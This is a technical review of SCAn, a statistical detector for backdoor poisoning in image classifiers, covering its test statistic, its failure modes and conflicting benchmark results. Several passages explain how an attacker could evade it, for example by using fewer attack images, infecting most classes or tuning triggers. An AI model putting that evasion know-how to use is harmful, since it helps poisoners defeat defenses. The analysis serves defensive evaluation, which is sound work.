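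*Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) shows the same behaviour in kidney cancer data, where k-means doesn't separate out a clearly visible outlying cluster with either two or three groups. The infected class in the example still has a J about 1.4 times that of a clean class, so it might stand out, but the defender would not get a usable list of poisoned images. With 1,000 attack images at the same distance, the correct split is almost stable and J is 6.5 times the clean value.

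In more than one dimension, the loop can also adjust the direction of the cut, which raises J for clean classes further. If the representations have 512 numbers, even a random split gives an average J of 512. For clean normal data, a standard bound limits the average J of the best split to about n(0.80 + √(512/n))². This bound is about 2,200 for an average GTSRB class of 912 images, compared with 581 for a cut in one dimension. Adding 800 attack images at a distance of 5 would give a J of about 10,700, far above the bound.

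### From J to J*

Since J is positive for every class, the defender needs to know how large it must be to indicate a backdoor. Tang and colleagues appeal to Wilks' theorem, which states that under certain conditions a statistic of this form follows a chi-squared distribution if H₀ is true. The distribution's degrees of freedom, k, equal the number of additional free parameters in H₁. A chi-squared distribution has mean k and variance 2k, and for k above 50 it is close to a normal distribution. They therefore rescale J to

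J̄ = (J − k)/√(2k)

and compare the result with the other classes:

J* = |J̄ − median of J̄| / (1.4826 × MAD of J̄)

This is the same outlier test that Neural Cleanse applies to its trigger patterns, and it measures spread by the median absolute deviation (MAD). SCAn reports a class as infected if J* exceeds exp(2) ≈ 7.39. Tang and colleagues give the confidence as more than 1 − 10⁻⁹. If J̄ followed a normal distribution with this median and spread, a clean class would have an even smaller chance of exceeding the threshold, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³.

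The first rescaling has no effect if k is the same for every class. Subtracting k shifts all the values and their median equally, and dividing by √(2k) changes the numerator and the MAD by the same factor. J* is then simply

|J − median of J| / (1.4826 × MAD of J)

This is fortunate, because the value of k is unclear. Tang and colleagues write that k may be as large as tens of thousands. But for the GTSRB network, a second mean adds only 512 parameters, and the total for an average class is about 1,400 if each image's label also counts as a parameter.

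### Why Wilks' theorem does not apply

Brazzale and Mameli (2022), in *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings*, list the conditions that Wilks' theorem requires. The number of parameters must be fixed, and different parameter values must describe different distributions. Mixtures violate the second condition when there is only one group. If the second group is empty, its mean can be anything, and if the two means are equal, the group sizes can be anything. Many parameter values therefore describe the same normal distribution, so the usual proof fails.

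The consequences can be mild. Shi and Drton (2024), in *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models*, study a test of one standard normal distribution against a mixture with a second, shifted one. They explain that as the sample size n grows, the likelihood ratio increases without limit instead of settling into a chi-squared distribution, but only at the rate of log log n, which is 2.1 for 5,000 images and 2.6 for a million. In simulations they review of a related test with fewer than 1,000 observations, the statistic roughly followed a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom instead of one.

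J departs from the theorem much more severely, because SCAn gives each image a definite label and uses only the density of that group. J is therefore not the likelihood ratio of a true mixture, which would add the two densities for each image, weighted by the sizes of the groups. Each label is in effect another parameter, so the number of parameters grows with the number of images. Under the theorem, J would average 1 for a clean class in one dimension, but the actual value for 5,000 images is about 3,183.

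For a clean class, J does not follow a chi-squared distribution, because the loop searches for a split that makes J large. It would follow one exactly, with k = 512 degrees of freedom for the GTSRB network, if the defender split the class without looking at the representations and the clean data were normal with covariance S_ε.

Shi and Drton analyse a valid alternative, the split likelihood ratio test, which fits the mixture to one part of the data and computes the likelihood ratio on the rest. With a threshold of −2 log α, the chance of a false alarm is at most α for any sample size. For α = 10⁻⁹, the threshold is 41.4. They prove that, in the one-dimensional problem they study, the test can detect mixtures about as close to a single normal distribution as the ordinary likelihood ratio test can.

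A defender could also use simulation, as in SigClust, a test for whether a clustering is real. According to *Consistency of Lloyd's Algorithm Under Perturbations* (2023), SigClust draws artificial data from a single normal distribution, clusters them in the same way as the real data, and compares the results. For SCAn, the defender would draw artificial classes with covariance S_ε and the same number of images as the real class, run the loop on each, and record J.

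Both alternatives assume that a single cluster is exactly normally distributed. *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (2013) warns that data from other distributions, such as a uniform one, may not count as a single cluster under SigClust's definition. Representations are only roughly normal, so with thousands of images per class, either method could flag clean classes as contaminated.

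J* avoids much of this problem by comparing each class with the others. If the loop raises J for every class, or if every class departs from a normal distribution in a similar way, the median rises too, and a class's difference from the median remains informative. SCAn's ability to detect a backdoor therefore depends on this comparison, not on Wilks' theorem. The comparison requires that the clean classes have similar values of J, that there are enough of them, and that they are in the majority.

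### When class sizes differ

J grows with the number of images, so a clean class can stand out merely because it is large. Suppose the classes have a median of 1,000 images with a MAD of 50, and J = 0.64·n for each clean class. A clean class with 1,600 images has

J* = (1,600 − 1,000) / (1.4826 × 50) ≈ 8.1

and SCAn reports it as infected. A clean class with 400 images gets the same score, because the formula takes the absolute value of the difference. A defender can avoid the second error by ignoring classes whose J is below the median.

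If class sizes vary more, the MAD increases and the test can miss a backdoor. When class sizes have a median of 1,000 images and a MAD of 500, a class with 200 normal images and 800 attack images at a distance of 5 has a J of 4,000 and a J* of 7.1, just below the threshold. Adding the same 800 attack images to a class of 1,000 normal ones would give a J* of 22.

The attack images also make the target class larger. In one of their main experiments, Tang and colleagues added attack images amounting to 2% of ILSVRC2012, or about 25,600 images. If these all had the same target label, the target class was about 21 times as large as an average class, and a defender could have found it by counting images. Under the one-dimensional formula, its J would also be about 21 times the usual value, even if the attack images were indistinguishable from the normal ones.

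The CIFAR-10 experiments are better evidence that SCAn detects the mixture itself, because 1,000 attack images made the target class only 20% larger and SCAn still separated infected from clean classes.

Dividing J by n would remove most of the effect of class size. The result is p(1 − p)d² for an infected class and 0.64 for a clean class in one dimension. With 512 dimensions, small classes would still have somewhat higher values, but the defender could correct for this by simulating clean classes of each size.

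### Too few classes or too many infected ones

With only two classes, J* can't detect anything. The median lies halfway between the two values of J, so both are equally far from it, and J* is 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67 for each class no matter how much the values differ. Tang and colleagues had this problem when they tested SCAn on another poisoning attack, Poison Frogs, with a classifier for dogs and fish. They compared J directly and found it far higher for the dog class, to which they had added 70 poisoned images. That comparison is suggestive, but it provides no threshold for a defender who doesn't know which class is infected.

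With three classes, J* can exceed the threshold, but it can also do so by chance. The MAD of three values is the smaller of the two gaps between neighbouring values, so J* is large whenever two of the values happen to be close together. If all three classes are clean and their values of J are independent draws from the same normal distribution, one of them exceeds 7.39 about 14% of the time. The stated confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹ requires many classes, because the MAD reliably measures the spread only when there are many values. CIFAR-10, with ten classes, falls between these two cases.

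An attacker can also interfere with the comparison by infecting many classes, each with its own trigger. Suppose a model has 43 classes, and the values of J for clean classes are spread evenly between 500 and 700. With no infected classes, the median is 600 and the MAD is 50, so SCAn flags any class with J above about 1,150. With 21 infected classes, the median is the highest clean value, 700, and the MAD is the full range of clean values, 200. The threshold rises to about 2,900, so SCAn can miss weaker backdoors.

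If one more class is infected, the infected classes form a majority and the median becomes the J of an infected class. SCAn may then miss every backdoor. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* acknowledges the same weakness in its own detector, which uses the same outlier test and threshold. Before they are compared with the median, the statistics were still much larger in fully infected models than for clean classes in other models, so a defender with a trusted model for the same task could compare its statistics with those of the suspect model. Tang and colleagues also argue that such a broad attack is easier to notice, because it lowers the model's accuracy and makes the triggers less reliable.

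### Judging one input at a time

SCAn can also check images as they reach a deployed model. The defender first estimates S_ε and splits each class using only the clean set. When a new image arrives, the program adds it to the class that the model assigned it to and runs the untangling loop on that class again. It flags the image if two conditions hold:

- The J* of the class is above 7.39.
- The image belongs to the group that contains fewer of the known clean images.

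The second condition is necessary because J* indicates only that a class contains two groups, not which one holds the attack images. Group size does not reliably identify them, since attack images can outnumber normal ones. If most of the known clean images fall in one group, the other group holds the attack images.

A single attack image barely changes J. Suppose the class contains 100 clean images, the average for CIFAR-10 with a clean set of 1,000, and the attack images lie at a distance of 5. The gap then adds 25 to J with one attack image, 227 with ten and 833 with fifty. For representations of 512 numbers, even a random split of a clean class gives J an average of 512 with a standard deviation of 32, so the 25 added by the first attack image is too small to distinguish from random variation.

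Tang and colleagues estimate that SCAn needs about 50 attack images before it can reliably detect further ones. This is a serious limitation if one success is enough for the attacker. The corrupt administrator in the earlier example could enter as the CEO dozens of times before SCAn raised an alarm. STRIP and SentiNet don't need to accumulate attack images first.

Rerunning the loop for every image is also slow. On GTSRB, *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* measured 13.58 seconds per image for SCAn, against 0.11 for SentiNet and 0.04 for STRIP. At that speed, SCAn could check a day's entries at an office door but not the images from a moving car. A defender could save time by storing incoming images and testing them in batches, but the alarm would come later.

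## What the defense's authors measured

Tang and colleagues first tested SCAn on GTSRB, ILSVRC2012 and MegaFace, which differ widely in the number and size of their classes. On each dataset they trained one clean model and four models infected with TaCT, each using a different trigger. Attack images made up 2% of the training set and cover images 1%. The infected models' accuracy on clean images was within half a percentage point of the clean model's.

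They computed J* for every class, using a random 10% of each dataset as the clean set. In the infected models, the target class scored higher than the clean classes "by orders of magnitude". They plotted these scores but did not give a false positive rate.

The gap is less impressive on the two larger datasets, because J grows with the number of images in a class. On MegaFace, 2% of the training set is about 80,000 images, while an average class has six. If all the attack images had the same target label, a defender could have found the infected class by sorting classes by size. The same is true of ILSVRC2012, as described earlier. On GTSRB, the attack images less than double the size of an average class, so the result is better evidence that SCAn detects two groups and not just a large class.

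Tang and colleagues also varied the size and position of a square trigger on GTSRB. A centred 2 × 2 pixel square mixed the attack and normal images most thoroughly, but SCAn still detected the target class.

### False alarms among classes and among pictures

To compare SCAn with other detectors, Tang and colleagues ran it on the same number of infected models as activation clustering: 1,376 on GTSRB and 320 on CIFAR-10 for each kind of backdoor. The table shows the share of clean items SCAn flagged when it caught 95%, 99% or 99.5% of the infected ones.

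| Items | Dataset | Backdoor | 95% caught | 99% caught | 99.5% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes (offline) | GTSRB | source-agnostic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Classes (offline) | GTSRB | TaCT | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.19% |
| Classes (offline) | CIFAR-10 | source-agnostic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Classes (offline) | CIFAR-10 | TaCT | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pictures (online) | GTSRB | source-agnostic | 0.20% | 0.55% | 0.74% |
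| Pictures (online) | GTSRB | TaCT | 0.32% | 1.10% | 1.82% |
| Pictures (online) | CIFAR-10 | source-agnostic | 0.19% | 0.21% | 0.34% |
| Pictures (online) | CIFAR-10 | TaCT | 0.47% | 0.48% | 0.75% |

At the 95% level under TaCT, the older detectors flagged between 21% and 95% of clean items.

In the offline test, SCAn examined the whole training set at once and labeled each class infected or clean. The 1,376 GTSRB models have 57,792 clean classes in total, so a false-positive rate of 0.15% means about 87 false alarms, or one for every 16 models. SCAn also found about 1,307 of the 1,376 target classes, so roughly 94% of the classes it flagged were infected. The CIFAR-10 models have only 2,880 clean classes, and SCAn flagged none of them.

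The false alarms on GTSRB appeared only under TaCT. The cover images may be the cause, since they give each cover class a group of pictures with the trigger and a group without it. Two of the 42 clean classes in each model were cover classes. If all the false alarms came from cover classes, SCAn flagged about 3% of those classes.

These rates depend on a threshold chosen to catch a given share of the known target classes. A real defender doesn't know the target classes and would have to use the published threshold of 7.39. Tang and colleagues give no separate rates for that threshold. The choice of threshold matters little if the scores of clean and infected classes are as far apart as in the first experiment, but it could matter a lot for a weaker backdoor.

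In the online test, SCAn checked 4,000 pictures one by one, half of them with the trigger. Its false-alarm rate was 0.32% on GTSRB and 0.47% on CIFAR-10, or about six and nine of the 2,000 clean pictures. Most of these false alarms were probably in the target class, because SCAn flags a picture only if the J* of its class is high, which should mostly happen there. If GTSRB's 43 classes were equally represented, only about 47 of the clean pictures would belong to the target class, and six false alarms among them would be about one in eight.

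The mixture of pictures also favoured SCAn, which needs about 50 attack images before it can reliably detect more. Missing the first 50 leaves a true positive rate of 97.5% when the test contains 2,000 attack images, but the rate would be only 17% if an attacker used the trigger 60 times. To reach 99% in the test, SCAn could miss at most 20 attack images, so it must have flagged some of the first 50. A lower threshold would make this possible and also explain why the false positive rate on GTSRB more than triples as the true positive rate rises from 95% to 99%.

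Tang and colleagues also tried two methods that repair a network instead of checking it. One uses a generative network to clean up the model, and the other compares the model with a copy retrained on noisy data. In 100 runs on CIFAR-10, TaCT's success rate fell only from 76% to 74% with the first method and from 98% to 92% with the second.

### Blended triggers and Poison Frogs

Tang and colleagues used a Hello Kitty picture at 20% strength (κ = 0.2) as a blended trigger, following earlier experiments by Chen, Liu and colleagues. SCAn detected this attack too, which is unsurprising because it works on representations and makes no assumption about the trigger's size or shape.

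Poison Frogs works differently. The attacker starts with a base picture b, such as a dog, and a target picture t, such as a fish, and searches for a picture x that minimises

‖R(x) − R(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term pulls the representation of x towards that of the fish, and the second keeps x looking like the dog. The weight β balances the two. Tang and colleagues also blended the fish into each poisoned picture at 30% strength. They made 70 such pictures and added them to the dog class, so the labels looked correct.

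The dog class then contained ordinary dogs and pictures whose representations resembled those of fish, the kind of mixture SCAn is designed to find. This fits the dog class's high J. But since J* is useless with only two classes, the experiment doesn't show that the complete detector would have raised an alarm.

### Several triggers with different targets

Tang and colleagues also planted several square triggers of different colours in one model, each with its own target class. With a clean set of 1%, SCAn began to miss infected classes at eight triggers. A clean set of 18% was enough when 21 of GTSRB's 43 classes were infected.

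The failure is more likely to come from the estimate of the within-class covariance S_ε than from the comparison between classes, because eight infected classes out of 43 should barely affect the median J. A 1% clean set has about 392 pictures, too few to measure the variation in all 512 directions, while an 18% set has about 7,058. Adding triggers also gives SCAn more chances to miss one, because each model's result depends on the infected class with the lowest J*.

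More clean data can't help once most classes are infected, but Tang and colleagues argue that such an attack is noticeable. When they targeted more than half of the classes in ILSVRC2012, accuracy on clean pictures fell from 76.3% to 71.1%, and the attack success rate fell from 99.3% to 58.4%.

This is a weak safeguard. A defender would notice the loss of five percentage points only if they knew what accuracy to expect, and an attacker who succeeds 58% of the time can try again. The figures also come from a model with about 1,000 classes, where a majority requires more than 500 triggers. An attacker would need only 22 triggers on GTSRB and six on CIFAR-10, and using so few might reduce accuracy much less.

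### Can an attacker predict the covariance matrix?

None of the attacks so far was designed to evade SCAn. Tang and colleagues also considered two ways an attacker who knows about the defense might try to do so.

In the first, the attacker trains a substitute network, estimates S_ε from it, and designs a trigger that SCAn should miss. This works only if the substitute's S_ε resembles the real network's. Tang and colleagues trained 100 networks on GTSRB with the same data, architecture and settings but different random starting weights, and compared S_ε for all 4,950 pairs. The distance between two matrices was about as large as the norm of a single matrix. They conclude that an attacker can't estimate S_ε accurately, even with the same training data.

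But a large distance between the matrices does not mean that SCAn behaves differently on the two networks. Suppose a network's representation has only two numbers, with variances of 4 and 1, and a second network is identical except that the two neurons have swapped places:

S = diag(4, 1) and S′ = diag(1, 4)

J is the same for both networks, because reordering the neurons does not change any Mahalanobis distance. But each matrix has a Frobenius norm of √17 ≈ 4.12 and the distance between them is √18 ≈ 4.24, so an attacker who compared them entry by entry would think that the first gave no information about the second.

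Nothing makes networks trained from different starting weights put similar features in the same neurons, so some of the measured distance may only reflect where the features are. The attacker also doesn't need to know S_ε, only to find a trigger that produces a low J on both the substitute and the real network. Tang and colleagues did not test whether such a trigger exists. In attacks on ordinary classifiers, pictures designed to fool a substitute often fool the real network too, though less reliably when the attacker wants a particular wrong label, as Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) note in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*.

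### Adjusting the trigger by trial and error

The second informed attacker repeatedly poisons the GTSRB training set with the current trigger, trains a network, runs SCAn, and uses the resulting J* to decide how to change the trigger. After 10,000 iterations, which took a month on a computer with two graphics processors, J* had not fallen meaningfully.

This attacker gets more feedback than a real one, who would not see J*. But the search method was poorly suited to the task. Tang and colleagues took it from Ilyas and colleagues, who designed it to fool a finished classifier by altering a picture in many small, random ways and observing how the output probabilities change. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries to estimate each gradient and needed a median of 11,550 queries to fool an ImageNet classifier.

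Each query in an attack on SCAn requires training a new network. Running 10,000 iterations in a month leaves about 4.3 minutes for each, enough for one or two trainings on GTSRB but not for 50. At that speed, 10,000 gradient estimates with 50 trainings each would have taken two to four years. Either each estimate used far fewer queries than in the original method, or an "iteration" was a single training and the search made only about 200 estimates.

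Randomness is a more serious problem. A finished classifier always gives the same answer for the same picture, but J* can vary between trainings even with the same trigger. The original method changes each pixel by about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. Unless all other randomness is fixed, the variation between trainings will hide the effect of such a small change on J*. The method then divides the difference by 0.001, which multiplies the noise by 1,000. With 50 queries, a standard deviation of 1 in J* becomes a standard deviation of about 141 in the gradient estimate for each pixel.

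Tang and colleagues conclude only that this algorithm could not find a trigger that evades SCAn. The experiment provides little evidence that no such trigger exists, because they kept the search method's original settings. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses, says that existing attacks with default settings are "not sufficient", because their designers tuned them to earlier defenses.

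### What the informed attacker did not vary

In both tests, the attacker could change only the trigger. Under the threat model, they could also have changed the number of attack images, the ratio of cover images to attack images, and the choice of source and cover classes.

The simplest option is to use fewer attack images, which directly lowers J. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example with a distance of 5 between the groups, cutting the attack images from 1,000 to 50 lowers the J of the correct split from about 20,800 to about 1,240, well below the 3,183 of a clean class in one dimension. A backdoor can work with about that few images, as Chen, Liu and colleagues showed by planting a source-agnostic one in a face recogniser with 57. After SCAn's publication, Qi and colleagues designed attacks that change the composition of the poisoned data. In the main TaCT tests of SCAn, attack images always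 made up about 2% of the training set.

Defenses often pass their designers' tests and fail later. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defenses against manipulated inputs, although the designers of each had tried to test it against an attacker who knew how it worked. They found that no single strategy worked on all thirteen and that attackers have to tailor the attack to the defense. An attacker facing SCAn would try to reduce the number of attack images, or their distance from normal ones, while keeping the backdoor effective.

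Three of SCAn's four designers later tested it against stronger attackers, who control the training process as well as the data. Tang, Wang and colleagues used SCAn to distinguish 200 clean models from 200 infected ones for each of six attacks on four datasets, in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022). Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On GTSRB, SCAn was 100% accurate against BadNets, 69% against an attack designed to mix the representations of attack and normal images, and 61.75% against their own new attack.

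The BadNets result partly addresses what the original tests left open. The poisoned images numbered only 10% of the source class, or about 91 for an average GTSRB class, compared with 800 in the original tests. SCAn can evidently work with far fewer attack images if their representations are distinct enough. The results for the other two attacks do not show that poisoning alone can evade SCAn, because those attacks rely on control of the training, which a TaCT attacker doesn't have.

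### The limits its designers acknowledge

One of the three limits Tang and colleagues acknowledge is that SCAn needs a set of clean data. They consider this reasonable because a model provider usually has trusted data for testing accuracy.

SCAn also needs attack images. Someone who downloads a model without its training data can't run the offline test, and the online test works only after the attacker has used the trigger repeatedly. Neural Cleanse and ABS don't need attack images because they search the model itself for a trigger.

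They tested SCAn only on image classifiers. They expect it could be extended to other tasks, such as code analysis, because a normal distribution described the representations well given tens of thousands of images. This is a conjecture, since they did not check whether programs vary in the same way within every label, as the assumption of universal variation requires.

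## What independent re-tests found

Three later comparisons of detectors include both TaCT and SCAn, and their results conflict. Two come from the same group at Princeton University, and the third comes from a different group. Qi and colleagues' study of latent separability proposes new attacks and compares them with six older ones, including TaCT. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) proposes confusion training, a detector that deliberately mislabels clean pictures during training, and compares it with older detectors on 11 attacks. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests SCAn and seven other detectors alongside its own, which subtracts from each representation the part that clean pictures of the same class can explain.

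All three papers present a new attack or a rival detector, so the researchers had little incentive to get the best performance from SCAn. But they reported many of their settings, which helps narrow down why the results differ.

Each pair of numbers in the table shows the percentage of attack images a detector removed, followed by the percentage of clean images it also removed. SPECTRE, a detector by Hayase and colleagues, rescales representations using an estimate of the clean images' spread.

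| Study | Dataset | Network | Attack + cover images | Clean set | SCAn | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | STRIP | SentiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, separability | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 150 + 150 (0.3% + 0.3%) | – | 100 / 4.9 | 33.1 / 5.4 | 62.9 / 4.3 | 100 / 0.2 | – | – |
| Qi and colleagues, separability | GTSRB | ResNet-20 | 118 + 118 (0.3% + 0.3%) | – | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3.0 | 97.5 / 17.8 | 0 / 0.1 | – | – |
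| Qi and colleagues, confusion training | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 150 + 150 (0.3% + 0.3%) | 2,000 | 0 / 1.6 | 0 / 4.5 | 25.3 / 4.4 | 100 / 2.0 | 50.7 / 9.8 | 100 / 5.0 |
| Qi and colleagues, confusion training | GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 196 + 196 (0.5% + 0.5%) | 2,000 | 100 / 2.6 | 99.5 / 9.6 | 98.7 / 25.3 | 0 / 5.5 | 35.9 / 11.6 | 22.1 / 5.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 1,000 + 1,500 (2% + 3%) | 300 | class missed | – | – | 91.8 / 0.2 | – | – |
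| Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 250 + 375 (0.5% + 0.75%) | 3,000 | class missed | – | – | 85.2 / 0.1 | – | – |
| Yang and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 200 + 300 (0.2% + 0.3%) | 6,000 | class missed | – | – | 89.0 / 0.0 | – | – |

The two studies by Qi and colleagues got opposite results for SCAn. In the separability study, it found every attack image on CIFAR-10 and none on GTSRB, while in the confusion-training study it found none on CIFAR-10 and all of them on GTSRB. Activation clustering's detection rate on GTSRB also differed, from 0% in the separability study to 99.5% in the confusion-training study. SPECTRE found 100% of attack images on CIFAR-10 and 0% on GTSRB in both studies. In the original tests by Tang and colleagues, SCAn caught 99.5% of the infected classes on both datasets with almost no false alarms.

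Qi and colleagues averaged each figure over only three training runs, and some of the averages combine all-or-nothing results. The 33.1% for activation clustering is what one run at 99% and two runs at 0% would give. The attack success rate after retraining averaged 65.2%, which is also consistent with the backdoor surviving at full strength in two runs and almost vanishing in the third.

Differences between the experiments are a more likely explanation for the conflicting results than luck, although luck could produce large gaps in so few runs. Even if SCAn had a 50% chance of success on each run in both studies, the chance of three successes in one study and three failures in the other would be only 1 in 32. This split occurred on two datasets, in opposite directions.

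### Missing the class or splitting it badly

SCAn can fail to detect that the target class is infected, or it can detect the infection but separate the attack images poorly from the normal ones. These failures have different remedies, because the first depends on how J compares between classes and the second depends on the result of the untangling loop within one class.

Yang and colleagues report that, under TaCT, SCAn did not identify the poisoned class on any of their three datasets. Across all attacks and datasets, it identified the right class in 17 of 30 cases. In those 17, it removed between 90% and 100% of the attack images and, to two decimal places, 0.00% of the clean ones.

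The 0% on CIFAR-10 in the confusion-training study probably also means that SCAn failed to find the target class. SCAn removed about 800 clean images on average and no attack images in any of the three runs. If it had flagged the target class and split it at random, it would have removed about half of the attack images. If it had split the class correctly but discarded the wrong group, it would have removed all 5,000 normal images of the class, or 10% of the clean data. The 800 images look like false alarms in other classes, since SCAn removed even more images, 2.4%, from unpoisoned CIFAR-10.

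SCAn's 100% result in the separability study came with a failure of the second kind. SCAn also removed 4.9% of the clean images, about 2,440, which is roughly half of one CIFAR-10 class. A poor split of the target class, with all 150 attack images and about half of the class's normal images on one side, is a more likely explanation than false alarms in other classes, because SCAn removed nothing when the dataset contained no poison. The earlier one-dimensional example would lead us to expect such a split when attack images are few. The samples that SCAn marked as poisoned in *PiDAn*'s experiments also suggest poor splits.

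A poor split of the training images can still prevent the backdoor. After Qi and colleagues retrained the network on the remaining images, the attack succeeded only 0.5% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell from 91.8% to 90.8%. Removing most of the attack images, however, may achieve almost nothing. Spectral signatures removed 62.9% of them and about as many clean images as the split did, but the attack still succeeded 96.4% of the time after retraining. About 56 attack images remained, which was enough to plant the backdoor again.

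SPECTRE's 0% on GTSRB also looks like a failure to select the right class. In the separability study, it removed images only from the class it ranked most suspicious. If that had been the target class, even a random selection would have included some attack images. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving SPECTRE the infected class and its number of attack images, so their results for SPECTRE measure only how well it separates attack images from the others in that class.

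### The number of attack images

J grows with the number of attack images, so SCAn should have more trouble when there are few of them. The original tests used 800 on GTSRB and 1,000 on CIFAR-10, while Qi and colleagues used between 118 and 196. In the confusion-training study, they chose the lowest rate at which each attack still worked well, reasoning that a real attacker would prefer it.

In the separability study, Qi and colleagues tested this effect directly for attacks other than TaCT by running five attacks on CIFAR-10, first with 150 attack images and then with 300. Each pair of numbers again shows the percentages of attack images and clean images that SCAn removed.

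| Attack | Trigger | 150 attack images | 300 attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | faint overlay on the whole picture | 0 / 0 | 94.7 / 0 |
| Dynamic | different for each picture | 62.9 / 0 | 96.3 / 0 |
| CL | patch on correctly labelled pictures | 66.7 / 4.0 | 100 / 0 |
| ISSBA | invisible, different for each picture | 91.8 / 0.9 | 97.0 / 0 |
| BadNets | patch | 99.1 / 3.5 | 100 / 0 |

SCAn was erratic with 150 attack images and sometimes removed many clean ones, but with 300 it found at least 94.7% of the attack images in every case and removed no clean ones. Qi and colleagues' TaCT experiments fall in the range where SCAn is unreliable, so small differences in the network or the training could easily determine whether it succeeds.

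This may also explain the conflicting results on GTSRB, where the confusion-training study used 196 attack images and the separability study used 118. If the distance between the groups were the same, J for a target class of average size would be about one and a half times as large with 196 images. GTSRB's classes also vary greatly in size, so a small infected class could have a lower J than a large clean one. These explanations are inferences, because the experiments also used different networks.

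The small number of attack images can't be the only reason SCAn found 0% of TaCT's attack images on CIFAR-10 in the confusion-training study. With the same network, clean set and number of attack images (150), SCAn found between 93.1% and 100% of the attack images from five other attacks. Something about TaCT itself must have made it harder to detect, probably its cover images. SCAn also found 0% under two newer attacks in which some images with the trigger keep their correct labels, but it found 87.7% under a fourth attack of this type, which used 2,500 attack images.

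The number of attack images explains even less of the conflict between Yang and colleagues and the original study. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues used 1,000 attack images (2%) and 1,500 cover images (3%), the same numbers as Tang and colleagues. SCAn had no false alarms in the original tests but failed to identify the class in the new ones.

Within their own CIFAR-10 experiments, however, SCAn's success did depend on the number of attack images:

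| Attack images | Attacks tested | Attacks where SCAn found the class |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7 | 1 |
| 1,000 (TaCT) | 1 | 0 |
| 2,500 | 4 | 4 |

One of the six failures with 500 attack images was against BadNets, the simplest of the attacks. Qi and colleagues had found that SCAn caught 99% to 100% of BadNets attack images on the same dataset with only 150 of them. SCAn was evidently much less sensitive in the tests by Yang and colleagues than elsewhere, so its failure under TaCT on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence about TaCT in particular.

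The results on the two larger datasets are also hard to attribute to the type of attack, because the number of attack images varied too. On Tiny ImageNet, the six attacks that SCAn detected used at least 1,000 attack images each, and the three it missed used 200 to 300. On CIFAR-100, the attacks it detected used at least 500, whereas TaCT used 250. However, SCAn missed one CIFAR-100 attack that used 500 images, which Qi and colleagues had designed to reduce latent separation. A fair comparison would run TaCT and a source-agnostic attack with the same number of attack images.

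### The clean set

Yang and colleagues gave every detector that needs trusted data 30 clean pictures per class, or 300 in total on CIFAR-10. The original tests used 1,000, and the confusion-training study used 2,000. A ResNet-18 representation has 512 numbers, but 300 pictures from ten classes can vary around their class means in at most 290 directions, so the estimated within-class covariance S_ε has no inverse. As a result, SCAn either leaves out at least 222 directions or depends on whatever correction the programmer added.

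This could explain why SCAn missed even BadNets on CIFAR-10. It found the infected class in five out of twelve attacks on that dataset, compared with six out of nine on each of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where the same 30 pictures per class add up to 3,000 and 6,000. Having more classes also makes the outlier test more reliable.

The evidence is indirect, however. Yang and colleagues varied the number of clean pictures per class, from 3 to 50, only for their own detector. In the original study, SCAn could still distinguish the target class with a clean set of 0.3% of the data, and 300 pictures are 0.6% of CIFAR-10, twice that share. A shortage of clean pictures also can't easily explain the failure under TaCT on CIFAR-100, where 3,000 pictures are enough to make S_ε invertible.

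It also does not explain the 0% in the confusion-training study. Qi and colleagues had 2,000 clean pictures from CIFAR-10, twice as many as Tang and colleagues, for representations of the same size. The random-matrix formula used earlier gives estimates between about 0.24 and 2.3 for a true variance of 1, compared with 0.08 and 3.0 for the original clean set.

### The network and data augmentation

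ResNet-20 and ResNet-18 have similar names but are very different networks. The version of ResNet-20 in the separability study has about 270,000 weights and represents each image with 64 numbers, while ResNet-18 has 11.2 million weights and uses 512 numbers. The covariance matrix therefore has 2,080 distinct entries for ResNet-20 and 131,328 for ResNet-18, so a clean set of a given size should give a much better estimate of the matrix for ResNet-20.

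This agrees with the CIFAR-10 results, where SCAn succeeded on ResNet-20 and failed on ResNet-18. On GTSRB, the reverse happened. Qi and colleagues observed that one of their attacks left attack and normal images much further apart in ResNet-18 than in ResNet-20, which should make detection easier on the larger network. The choice of network probably affects detection, but not in the same direction for every dataset and attack.

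The original network had six convolutional and two dense layers and classified 84.9% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, whereas the ResNets in the later tests reached about 92% to 95%. None of the three re-tests ran TaCT on the original network, so the network's effect can't be separated from the effects of the other changes.

The training pictures can also make a difference. Qi and colleagues found that attack and normal images under TaCT remained visibly separate in CIFAR-10 networks trained with data augmentation. For GTSRB, they augmented the data with random rotations.

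Tang and colleagues saw the two groups mix when they plotted the first two principal components of a GTSRB network. Qi and colleagues saw them separate using t-SNE, which can show a separation not visible in the first two components, so the two plots do not directly contradict each other. The stronger evidence is that SCAn and SPECTRE both removed every attack image on CIFAR-10.

Qi and colleagues noticed that augmentation could change a detector's results considerably. Because a defender wouldn't know whether to use it, they tested each detector on models trained with and without augmentation and reported the better result. The figures from the separability study are therefore upper bounds. SCAn's 100% on CIFAR-10 may hold only with augmentation or only without it, but its 0% on GTSRB means it failed both ways.

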